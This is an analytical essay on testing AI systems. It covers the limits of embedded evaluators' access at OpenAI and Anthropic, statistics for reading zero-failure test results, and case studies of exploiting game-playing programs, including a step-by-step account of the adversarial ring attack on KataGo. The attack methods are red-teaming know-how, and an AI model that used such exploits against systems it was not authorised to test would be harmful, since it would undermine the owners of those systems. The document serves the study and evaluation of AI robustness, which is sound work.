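Transluce doesn't think its own access fulfills Altman's promise, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls that access "not comparable" to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards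 for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Evaluators need to hear from engineers with private worries, but these rules make it hard for those engineers to speak up unnoticed.

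OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own evaluators. Transluce takes no pay from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially.

Refusing payment doesn't remove every incentive to please the company, because access is valuable to an evaluator in much the same way as money, and only the company can supply it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, under which Transluce will report its working conditions. He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no such standard can stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI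 will decide whether to grant it, though this doesn't show that Transluce will soften its report.

Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026, and Apollo's four months can't end before March 2027, so anyone judging the two pilots in December could judge only their terms. Anthropic's terms, at least for METR, are clearly closer to what both chief executives promised. Its other partners have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

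### A short engagement or a long one

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a short visit limits what people can check. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. More days would have let people check more of the agents' work, though they wouldn't have solved the problem entirely.

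A tester who stays also learns from the system. OpenAI's semi-professional Dota tester was still there a month after the bot first beat him, when he played a game against Arteezy. Arteezy led throughout, but the tester surprised him with a strategy learned from the bot. Arteezy could recall only one professional who had ever used it against him. Fan likewise learned to read AlphaGo's confidence from its moves through long experience with it.

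A newcomer, however, has no settled idea of what the system can do. A resident tester who has watched it defend well in one area for three months may stop attacking that area, even after retraining has changed the defence. Long service also makes it harder to stay detached from the team. OpenAI's reasonable compromise in 2017 was to have one resident tester and bring in professionals for a few games each. Embedded evaluators spend their first weeks learning their way around the company's systems, so six weeks looks too short for more than a trial, which is what Transluce calls it.

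### Signs of a bad choice

A tester who no longer wins may have fallen too far behind the system, but teams can draw this conclusion too early. A tester who loses ten games in a row, as Arteezy did, could still have up to about a 26 per cent chance of winning each game (at that rate, ten straight losses happen one time in 20). After 30 straight losses, the limit is about 10 per cent. A tester who loses every game can still be worth keeping, as Sumail was, if the team keeps learning from the games.

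Reports that stop being surprising are a worse sign, because the tester may be reusing one good trick. The simplest check is to compare this month's reports with last month's and count only the new weaknesses. If there are none, the team can give the same version to a new tester for a few days without showing them the earlier reports. If the new tester quickly finds something different, the original tester was stuck. Within days of Sumail's verdict, the crowd at The International found weaknesses that the professionals had missed.

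The last sign is visible before any testing starts. Suppose the tester finds a serious failure a week before release and the head of the project ignores it. If nobody else will receive the report, the project has chosen the wrong terms, and a better tester won't help. Transluce's access is limited, but it can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted report.

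## Running the sessions and reading their results

DeepMind has never published how Fan Hui organised his games against AlphaGo, but the testing of SearchBot, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, is better documented. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) invited two Diplomacy champions to look for weaknesses in their program and published the scores in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*.

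In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power, such as France or Turkey. Every turn, they write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, then reveal them together. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players rarely manage this without help from a rival, but in the no-press version they may not talk, so they can only signal through their moves. Many games end in a draw, in which the survivors share the win. The average score per player is therefore one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

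SearchBot starts from a network called the blueprint, which learned from 46,148 online games to imitate human players. Each turn, SearchBot lists the orders the blueprint rates most likely for every power, simulates combinations of them a few moves ahead, and picks orders that do well against what the other powers will probably do.

### Freezing a version and choosing what the tester sees

Testing starts with a frozen copy of the program, which must include its settings as well as its network. SearchBot typically took about 20 minutes per turn in slow online games. In fast games, including those against the two champions, it took about two minutes, considered fewer orders and looked fewer turns ahead. A report that SearchBot fails in some position is hard to use if the engineers don't know which settings the tester faced.

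Teams find it hard to leave a program unchanged during a long test. SearchBot played 116 games anonymously on a Diplomacy website and scored 26.6 per cent, almost twice the average. Over the three months the games took, Gray and colleagues fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network, because stopping their research for that long would have been impractical. The score is therefore an average over several versions of the program. In a tester's log, the same problem shows up as a trick that stops working on a particular date. The team can avoid this by giving the tester an unchanged copy while development continues, and by logging the version with every game.

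The team then decides what the tester sees. A tester who sees only the moves has the same information as a future opponent, so an opponent could probably find the same exploits. A tester who also sees the program's estimates and planned lines can notice an error before it does any damage, much as Fan checked AlphaGo's win-rate estimate against his own reading of a position. SearchBot can print the orders it considered for each power, with their probabilities and expected scores, so a reader can check whether the order that would have saved the game was among them. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some endgames it wasn't.

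A tester who sees the program's estimates may start to believe them and stop testing positions where the program is confident but wrong. If the tester's own assessments match the program's number almost every time, this has probably happened. It helps if the tester writes down a judgement before looking at the estimate. Some exploits depend on seeing the estimate to time an attack, so the tester should repeat any success with the display off.

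### Exploring and forming a hypothesis

Experts tend to play the openings they like when they work without direction, and after a week the game records look much the same. Gray and colleagues partly prevented this by making the champions play every power equally often. A tester can also list situations to reach and set aside some sessions for the kind of silly play that beat OpenAI's Dota bot.

After some games, the tester should write down a guess about the weakness before testing it. "Weak in endgames" is too vague, because any lost endgame would seem to confirm it. Gray and colleagues noticed, more precisely, that when one power was about to win unless the others combined against it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the powers it should have been helping. A tester can check this by setting up such a position.

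It is best to record what happened separately from guesses about why. Andrew Goff, three times world champion at Diplomacy, commented on some of SearchBot's games and thought that one of its moves, into Burgundy, was premature. He suspected that SearchBot had learned to do this by training against other programs. He may be right about the move, but SearchBot had learned from human games, so an engineer who acted on his explanation would have looked for a training method that nobody had used.

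Gray and colleagues offer three possible causes for the endgame failure. A player with many units has so many possible orders that SearchBot's list may leave out the right ones. The human games may contain too few similar endgames to learn from. Or the network, which receives only the board and the latest moves, may predict badly how a player responds to being attacked. A tester with enough access could test the first explanation by lengthening the list and replaying the same position. If SearchBot then stopped the leader, the short list was the cause.

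### From one failure to a weakness

Next the tester has to reproduce the failure. SearchBot chooses its orders partly at random, so it can blunder in a position once and play well there the next time. The tester should restore the position and replay it perhaps 20 times, then try to reach it in new games.

The usual mistake is to keep trying until the trick works and report only the success. A trick that works one time in 20 has a 92 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. Research on language models has the same problem, since an attack success rate may refer to single attempts or to the best of many, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester should also try the trick on another version or another program, because a trick that beats every opponent may be good play rather than a weakness in the program.

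Once the failure is repeatable, the tester simplifies the case that triggers it by removing one thing at a time, putting it back if the failure disappears. For SearchBot's endgame problem, the tester could remove units and minor powers until only the leader, SearchBot and one potential ally remain. If the program starts making a different error, the tester has removed too much. The simplified position may be one that no real game could reach, so the report should also include the original game.

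The tester then varies the small case to find out how far the weakness extends. For example, the tester might check whether SearchBot still attacks its ally if the leader has 15 centres instead of 17, or if the ally didn't attack first. In Go, a tester can rotate or mirror the whole board, and the correct move rotates or mirrors with it. A program that fails in only one of the eight orientations has a much narrower problem than one that fails in all of them.

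At this stage, the tester also decides how many separate weaknesses the failures represent. If one repair would fix 30 variants of a trick, reporting them as 30 discoveries overstates the tester's productivity. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to decide whether a failure is new. Testers can sort failures into fixed categories, measure how similar each one is to earlier failures, or ask whether existing repairs would have prevented it. The last method seems best for an embedded tester, who works with the people making the repairs.

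Finally, the log should include failed attempts. Without them, nobody can tell a weakness that testers triggered in three of three tries from one they triggered in three of 60. The next tester also needs to know which ideas earlier testers tried. If nearly every attempt in a log succeeded, some entries are probably missing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about this "file-drawer" risk of results going unreported.

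### Two champions against three bots

The champions were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one human played against six copies of the same bot. The three bots were DipNet, an earlier program by other researchers that imitated human play; the blueprint on its own; and SearchBot. The humans played each power five times against each bot, for a total of 35 games per bot. A human score below 14.3 per cent meant the human had not exploited the bot.

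| Human's score against | All 35 games | As Austria | As England | As France | As Germany | As Italy | As Russia | As Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | 40% | 28.4% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45.1% |
| The blueprint | 22.5% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 33% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So the humans exploited DipNet and the blueprint but not SearchBot. Gray and colleagues credit search with the largest improvement. Adding search cut the humans' score by 16.8 percentage points, barely more than the 16.6 from improving the imitation, but the proportional cut was much larger.

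Including two weaker bots, DipNet and the blueprint, strengthened the design because the champions' scores against them show that 35 games were enough to exploit a weak bot. Without those scores, the champions' 5.7 per cent against SearchBot might have meant only that 35 games were too few to exploit any bot.

The fixed order of play weakens the comparison between the bots. With each power, the human played five games against DipNet, then five against the blueprint, then five against SearchBot. Before meeting SearchBot, they had already played ten games with the same power against related bots. If practice helped, SearchBot was even harder to exploit than the scores suggest. But the champions may also have been tired by then, or have kept trying tricks that had worked on the weaker bots. The scores therefore mix these effects with the differences between the bots. Gray and colleagues could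 have had one champion start with SearchBot and the other with DipNet, or randomized the order for each power. The games against each bot should still be consecutive, so that the tester can learn its habits.

The sample is also small. A score of 5.7 per cent over 35 games is two points, equivalent to two outright wins. If the humans did win two games, that result could be chance, because players who break even in the long run, winning one game in seven, would win two or fewer out of 35 about 11 per cent of the time. Gray and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and write that the results "suggest" SearchBot is less exploitable than earlier bots, which is fair. But in their abstract they call it "unexploitable by expert humans", which 35 games can't establish.

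The humans scored both points playing as France, the power with which they had done worst against the other two bots. This could be chance, since two wins placed at random among the 35 games would fall on the same power about 12 per cent of the time. It could also mean that SearchBot defends badly against France. Under the procedure above, that is a hypothesis, and the next step would have been to play another 20 games as France.

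The humans' scores may also understate how badly the bots could be beaten. Gray and colleagues trained a program to exploit the blueprint, and it scored at least 54 per cent, compared with the champions' 22.5, so the champions had evidently found some of the blueprint's weaknesses but not the worst of them. SearchBot was too slow to train an opponent against, so nobody knows how well one would have done.

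### What a session without failures supports

A team that wants to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a failure that occurs at rate *p* needs about 3/*p* tests, and the same calculation works in reverse. If *n* independent games produce no failure, setting the chance of that, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After *n* games without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. The bound is about 8 per cent after 35 clean games and 1 per cent after 300. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a test this long would produce at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons reporting operations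 with no deaths or complications, and reminded them that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed a failure, but a Go tester who doesn't realise that a group is dead will report no failures in that game. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they checked for adverse effects.

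One way to check whether a tester would find a weakness is to use a positive control, a system known to have it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean campaign, one that reports no serious weakness, should change the odds that a system is unsafe. Suppose a tester's campaigns find a serious weakness in 90 per cent of unsafe systems and report one, rightly or wrongly, in 10 per cent of acceptable systems. A clean campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the tester would report a serious weakness in 85 per cent of acceptable systems, a clean campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. A project could at least give its tester an old version with a known flaw, without mentioning the flaw, and see how long the tester takes to find it.

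Even with perfect detection, the bound doesn't apply to an expert tester's games, because the tester uses each game to plan the next and so the games aren't independent. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial, and that an independent repeat would need a different person starting from scratch. By this count, two experts who each play for months and find nothing have produced two clean trials. The formula then gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the chance that the next such expert would succeed. Ten such experts would lower it to 26 per cent.

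That figure still only covers experts like the ones already hired, and a new attacker may play in ways that none of them tried. If a Go program's rare flaw never comes up in 300 test games, the bound of 1 per cent may be correct for games like those, but it does not hold against an attacker who steers every game towards the flaw. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result puts no limit on failures under a different distribution of inputs, unless something is known about how the two distributions are related.

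Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and use by giving more weight to the kinds of task that are rarer in testing than in use. To apply it, the team must know how often each kind occurs in both, and every kind that occurs in use must have had some chance of appearing in the tests. A team almost never has this information about a future attacker. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out a further problem, which is that developers who know the test in advance may have adjusted the system to pass it.

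For the bound to hold, the tester must also fix the number of games beforehand. A program that fails in one game in ten has only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through 35 games without a failure. But if the tester restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first clean run of 35, that run is certain to occur eventually, after about 390 games on average. A report that mentioned only the last 35 games would give a bound of 8 per cent for a program whose true failure rate is 10 per cent.

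Li and colleagues' method lets a tester check the results after every session and stop at any time. They picture a gambler betting that the next session has less than, say, a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure. In a simple version, each session multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if it shows no new kind of failure and by 0.1 if it does. If the true chance is 10 per cent or more, these bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. The tester can stop when the money reaches that level.

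If no new failures appear, this takes 32 sessions. Fixing the number in advance would take 29, so being able to stop early adds only three. One new kind of failure raises the total to 57. Systems that fail in many ways take far longer. Li and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories, and needed 3,045 sessions on average to get below 10 per cent. That would take one tester, running ten sessions a day, more than a year of working days.

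### What the report has to contain

A reader can't judge a list of weaknesses, or a report that none were found, without knowing how the tester worked. Six details matter most, and the Diplomacy study reports some of them.

| Item | What the report should state | What the Diplomacy study gives |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version and its settings, and whether users will get the same one | Three named bots and the search settings; the website games used a program that changed |
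| Access | What the tester could see, change and replay | Repeated games against six copies; nothing on whether the humans saw the bots' estimates |
| Hours | Time spent on preparation, play and analysis | Nothing |
| Tester's skill | Results in this particular task, and earlier experience with the system | First and second place at a world championship |
| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures, and what counts as one | 35 games per bot, with scores for each power but not for each player |
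| Stopping rule | When testing was due to end, and whether the results changed that | Five games per power against each bot |

Moore and Fried's titles show why the report should describe testers' skill in the particular task. They won them at full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate. Negotiating skill is no use against a no-press bot, which can't receive messages. Moore and Fried were clearly strong players, but their titles don't establish that they were the best people to exploit that kind of bot.

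McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask AI companies for several of the same details: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the number of runs. Their checklist covers sets of test questions about chemistry and biology, so a report on a human tester has to add the tester's hours and the stopping rule. It should also state whether the tester worked on an earlier version than the one released, which *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to disclose.

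Even an exact count of attempts can be hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 test prompts produced a response that the company judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive one response at a time, and the rate of harmful responses can't be calculated from the published figures.

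Readers will also want to compare reports, for instance to see whether this year's system is harder to break than last year's. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Both tests need the same definition of success, number of tries per attack and kinds of attack. If last year's tester had a week and this year's had a month, a higher success rate may only reflect the extra time.

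Suppose two professionals each spend 60 hours testing a Go program at its match settings, seeing only its moves. They play 140 games between them, a number fixed in advance, and find no repeatable failure. The team can report that two professionals each tested this version for 60 hours without finding a repeatable failure. It shouldn't report that the program fails in fewer than 2.1 per cent of games, although the formula gives that figure for *n* = 140.

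## Training a program to find weaknesses, and what people add to it

KataGo would probably have passed a test by human experts. Go players had used it since 2019 to play against and to analyse their own games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either of the two weaknesses their paper describes. The team found both by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

### Training against a frozen opponent

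This second program, the adversary, learns much as KataGo does, but it plays against a frozen version of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It also learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

In a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its only special access is to the output of KataGo's network, which it can get for any position. It has no access to the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

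The adversary needs this access for its search. A program that looks ahead has to predict its opponent's replies. In self-play it can use its own network for both sides, but the adversary uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The faster version of this method uses that network without any search, so it predicts weaker replies than KataGo would play when searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for every reply, which is usually too slow.

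Wang and colleagues started the adversary from a random network because they wanted it to explore odd ways of playing rather than become a slightly better KataGo. A random player loses almost every game to a strong program and has few wins to learn from, so they trained it in stages. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to a later one once it was winning more than half its games. When it could beat the strongest network without search, they turned on KataGo's search and kept raising it, from 2 visits per move (a visit is one step of the search) to 131,072.

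### The passing attack

KataGo's strongest network plays like a weak professional even without search. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against it by securing one corner, letting KataGo take the rest of the board, placing a few stones in KataGo's area and passing. KataGo then passed too, which ended the game.

Any human would have called the adversary's few stones dead and given KataGo the win. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules they counted as alive, so KataGo scored nothing for the empty points around them, while the adversary scored its whole corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network typically predicted a win by about 135 points, even though it was one move away from losing by about 86.

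Gleave and colleagues recall that some Go players doubted whether this was a real exploit, because it works only under computer rules. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues made the same criticism in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They pointed out that players normally capture all the dead stones before applying these rules, and that, judged realistically, the adversary still loses to KataGo.

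Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any others, and that they had set it to play by these rules with its options for human-style play switched off. So KataGo did lose under the rules it was playing by, but the critics were right that the attack revealed little about how well it judges a Go position. The weakness was also shallow, because the attack stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 or more visits per move.

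The team then changed KataGo so that it could not pass when passing might still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the team trained a new adversary against it.

### The ring attack

The new adversary won by capturing a large group of stones. Suppose four white stones form a square near one corner, so hemmed in that any player would call them dead. KataGo, playing Black, has surrounded them with a closed ring of stones. White now builds a looser line of stones around the ring. Unless the ring connects to another black group or captures some of the white stones inside or outside it, White can fill the empty points beside it one by one and capture the entire ring.

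Wang and colleagues' Go expert went through one such game move by move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's win-rate estimate was above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary began the doomed-looking square at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74, then spent more than 100 moves closing in. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. A player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

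In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, and often collapses only one move before the capture. This looks a lot like AlphaGo's delusions, except that an opponent can cause it in game after game.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
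| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

These results are against KataGo without the patch, so the adversary was not just exploiting a side effect of the patch. Against KataGo with the patch and 4,096 visits, it won 95.7 per cent of games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

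More search clearly helps KataGo, although the last two rows of the table rest on 50 games each and the difference between them could easily be chance. When the team gave KataGo 500,000 visits in ten decisive positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600, it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary had learned to set traps that take more search to see when its opponent searches more. When the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

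The adversary was still a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it. The team also ran it on the KGS Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies in those games, which handicapped it against people, but Wang and colleagues doubt that modelling its human opponents better would have helped much.

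Adversaries can also beat programs other than KataGo in this way. Wang and colleagues describe similar work at DeepMind by Timbers and colleagues, whose adversary won 90 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search and 65 per cent when the copy used 800 visits.

### What people did with it

David Wu, KataGo's creator, thinks the program misjudges rings because it counts the same empty points several times. He suggests that information about the points beside a ring travels through the network much as if it were going round the ring, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to a point it has already counted. The repeated counting would lead it to rate the group as very safe.

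The team tested part of this by making pairs of almost identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but kept the best next moves the same and changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring shape triggers the error. The result also fits Wu's explanation, but some other fault in how the network handles loops could produce it.

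Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack from records of the adversary's games. Wang and colleagues break his method down into steps:

1. Set up a small group of stones and get the program to surround it, making a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

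Pelrine, playing without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won every time. A human professional with nine stones would be almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each using 100,000 visits per move.

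The attack transferred to other programs much better when people used it. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search kept predicting the replies that KataGo would have made. It won just 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, though even those scores are remarkable for a player of beginner's strength. A person who understands the plan can adapt it when the opponent answers differently. Besides Pelrine's wins, other players have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Fine Art, Leela Zero and Sai.

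The human wins show that people can beat many programs with this trick, but not how often it works against each one. The record of the 15 games on KGS is complete, but elsewhere, players who beat a famous program are more likely to publish the game than players who tried the trick and failed.

### Why years of play had missed it

People had found many other faults in Go programs, but no one had found a reliable ring attack. Wang and colleagues list several of these faults, mostly from discussion with Wu. Programs misread ladders, a simple chase across the board that beginners learn early. They sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to be captured, and they go wrong in a few very complicated openings. Wu had dealt with all three faults in KataGo by hand, for instance by adding a separate routine to read ladders.

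One reason players had not found the exploit is that closed rings are very rare in ordinary games. A human opponent would also punish the attempt, since even a weak player can see the encirclement coming. A professional looking for the exploit in a game against KataGo would have had to open with bad moves, give up most of the board and play on for 100 moves or more while KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99 per cent, and most would have resigned before then. Many players were also using KataGo to check their judgement, so they had little reason to look for places where it was wrong.

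The adversary started from random play, so it had no good habits to unlearn, and it kept anything that won. Even so, it took about a million games to train. The Go expert sampled games from across its training and found no consistent strategy at the start. Later the adversary attacked large groups that had few empty points next to them, often surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured. It settled on the ring attack only about halfway through training.

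The expert noticed that this middle version of the attack worked worse against one of KataGo's early, weak networks. The weak network seemed to play many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

The passing attack probably survived because human players had no chance to benefit from it. Gleave and colleagues note that it doesn't work under human rules.

### Searching for positions instead of training an opponent

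Lan and colleagues looked for blunders without playing games against the program. Their method starts from a recorded game and adds one or two meaningless stones, usually inside territory that one side already controls. It uses a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 steps of search, to check that the extra stones leave the chances of winning roughly unchanged. It then looks for additions that make the program under test switch from a good move to a losing one.

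They tried this on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, with KataGo using 50 steps of search per move. One added stone was enough to cause a blunder in 21 per cent of the games, and two were enough in 68 per cent.

The mistakes also had to be ones a person could see. Three amateurs looked at a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They could confirm all of the program's bad moves when it had played without search, but only 70 per cent when it had used search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

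After reading through the examples, Lan and colleagues also offered an explanation: the network relies too heavily on the most recent move, and the most recent moves were the meaningless stones. In one case, KataGo's network found the right move again once it was also given the opponent's last real move.

Unlike the ring attack, this method gives engineers thousands of candidate positions from all sorts of games. But as Lan and colleagues admit, it can't steer a program into any of them. Another limit is that the examiner is also KataGo. If it misjudges a position in the same way, as it probably would with a ring, it will tend to rate the losing move as good, and the search will miss the position.

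*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends the search for positions to other programs. It presents MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a program does badly. MADRID doesn't train an opponent or depend on how the program works inside. Its search collects many different solutions instead of the single best one, which should help it avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

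Some failures can be identified without a human judge. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that produce chess moves one at a time from the moves so far. The attacker plays only legal moves, and in one version it picks the move that gives the model the highest probability of an *illegal* reply. The rules of chess determine whether the attack has worked. By contrast, the chess program Stockfish needs a long search to solve some of the positions in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), but a slow answer may only mean that the puzzle is hard. A strong player would have to decide whether it points to a weakness.

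### Adversaries inside the training

A team can also build adversaries into the training of its own program. The best-known example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army and fight in real time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the program in *AlphaStar* (2019) on 24 January. AlphaStar then lost a live exhibition game to MaNa, which brought its overall record to 10–1, bit-tech reported.

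MaNa may well have found in one game a weakness that the training had missed, but the score doesn't show whether he did, because the program had changed and he had already had five games to learn how it played. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* points out that the earlier versions of AlphaStar could zoom out to see more of the map at once than their opponents, while the version in the live game could not.

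*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that followed in the autumn. That version trained in a league of many programs that kept developing strategies and counter-strategies. Some of them, called exploiters, were there to find weaknesses in the main program or in the league as a whole. DeepMind (2019) says that the league training was fully automated and that the resulting program ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the official server. It would be unfair to judge this later league by the January loss.

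The team automated the training but still worked with experts. Wünsch, who had lost 5–0 to the program, is one of the paper's authors. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained towards set goals are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters, which had no such goals.

*Search-contempt* (2025) does something similar for chess within a single program. Its search steers toward positions that the network misjudges, such as one it rates as good for White when Black is better, so that the next round of training can correct the error. This should work well when searching a few moves deeper reveals the mistake. It would probably help less with an error like KataGo's rings, which persisted even with a billion visits.

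There is evidence that ordinary self-play also makes a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and adversaries trained against frozen versions of it. The adversaries gained about 1.0 units per round against a version with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. These gains are a minimum, since a better adversary might have won more.

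### Dividing the work

The KataGo project began when Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, suspected that the program had a weakness. He built a strange board by hand on which Black can always win by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40 per cent of the games as Black. The position would hardly ever come up in a real game, but the result gave the team reason to think that a search would find failures that could occur in one.

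A program is the right choice for that search. It will play a million ugly games that would bore or embarrass an expert, and it reaches positions an expert has no reason to examine. An expert would waste their time trying to match that volume.

People had to judge whether the weaknesses the program found mattered. The passing attack won nearly every game, so the win rate alone would have suggested that the work was finished. The team found the ring attack, which is far more serious, only after blocking the passing attack. An automated adversary will exploit a quirk of the scoring as readily as a deep misjudgement, so someone who knows the game should look at its wins early, before the team trains it further.

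The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move. Pelrine found that it had reached a winning position in five of those losses. In all five, it found the right move once the team had it simulate KataGo's search more fully. So the 82 per cent in the table understates how vulnerable KataGo was, which nobody could have learned from the win rate alone.

Most of this evidence comes from one team's work on one game, where each test takes few resources and the rules determine the winner. When a program can't check whether an attempt has succeeded, people will have to do more of the judging and probably more of the searching.

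If a project has an automated adversary, the most useful job for an embedded tester is probably to study the adversary's games, work out the plan behind them and try to win with it by hand, as Pelrine did. A tester who can win this way against several versions of the system has found a real weakness and roughly understands it. If the tester keeps losing, either the explanation is wrong or the exploit depends on exact moves that no person could reproduce, and the engineers should know which before they try to fix the weakness.

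## What human and automated testing cost

A hired expert can start attacking a system on the first day. The adversary that beat KataGo had to play about a million training games first, but the team could then run it as often as it liked. Most projects face a similar choice between human testers, who cost little to start but a lot per attempt, and an automated adversary, which costs a lot to build but very little per attempt. A team can also rerun the adversary on every new version of the system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) adds that manual testing takes extensive planning and can miss some lines of attack.

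### A formula for the cost of findings

The cost of finding *k* weaknesses is roughly

cost = *F* + *k* · *a* / *y*

where *F* is the fixed cost of getting started, *a* is the cost of one attempt, and *y* is the yield. If the yield is 1 in 50, each new weakness takes 50 attempts on average and costs 50 times *a*.

The figures in this example are invented:

| | Fixed cost | Cost per attempt | Yield | Cost per finding |
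|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | $20,000 | $50 | 1 in 50 | $2,500 |
| Machine with the better yield | $60,000 | $0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 |
| Machine with the worse yield | $60,000 | $0.05 | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 |

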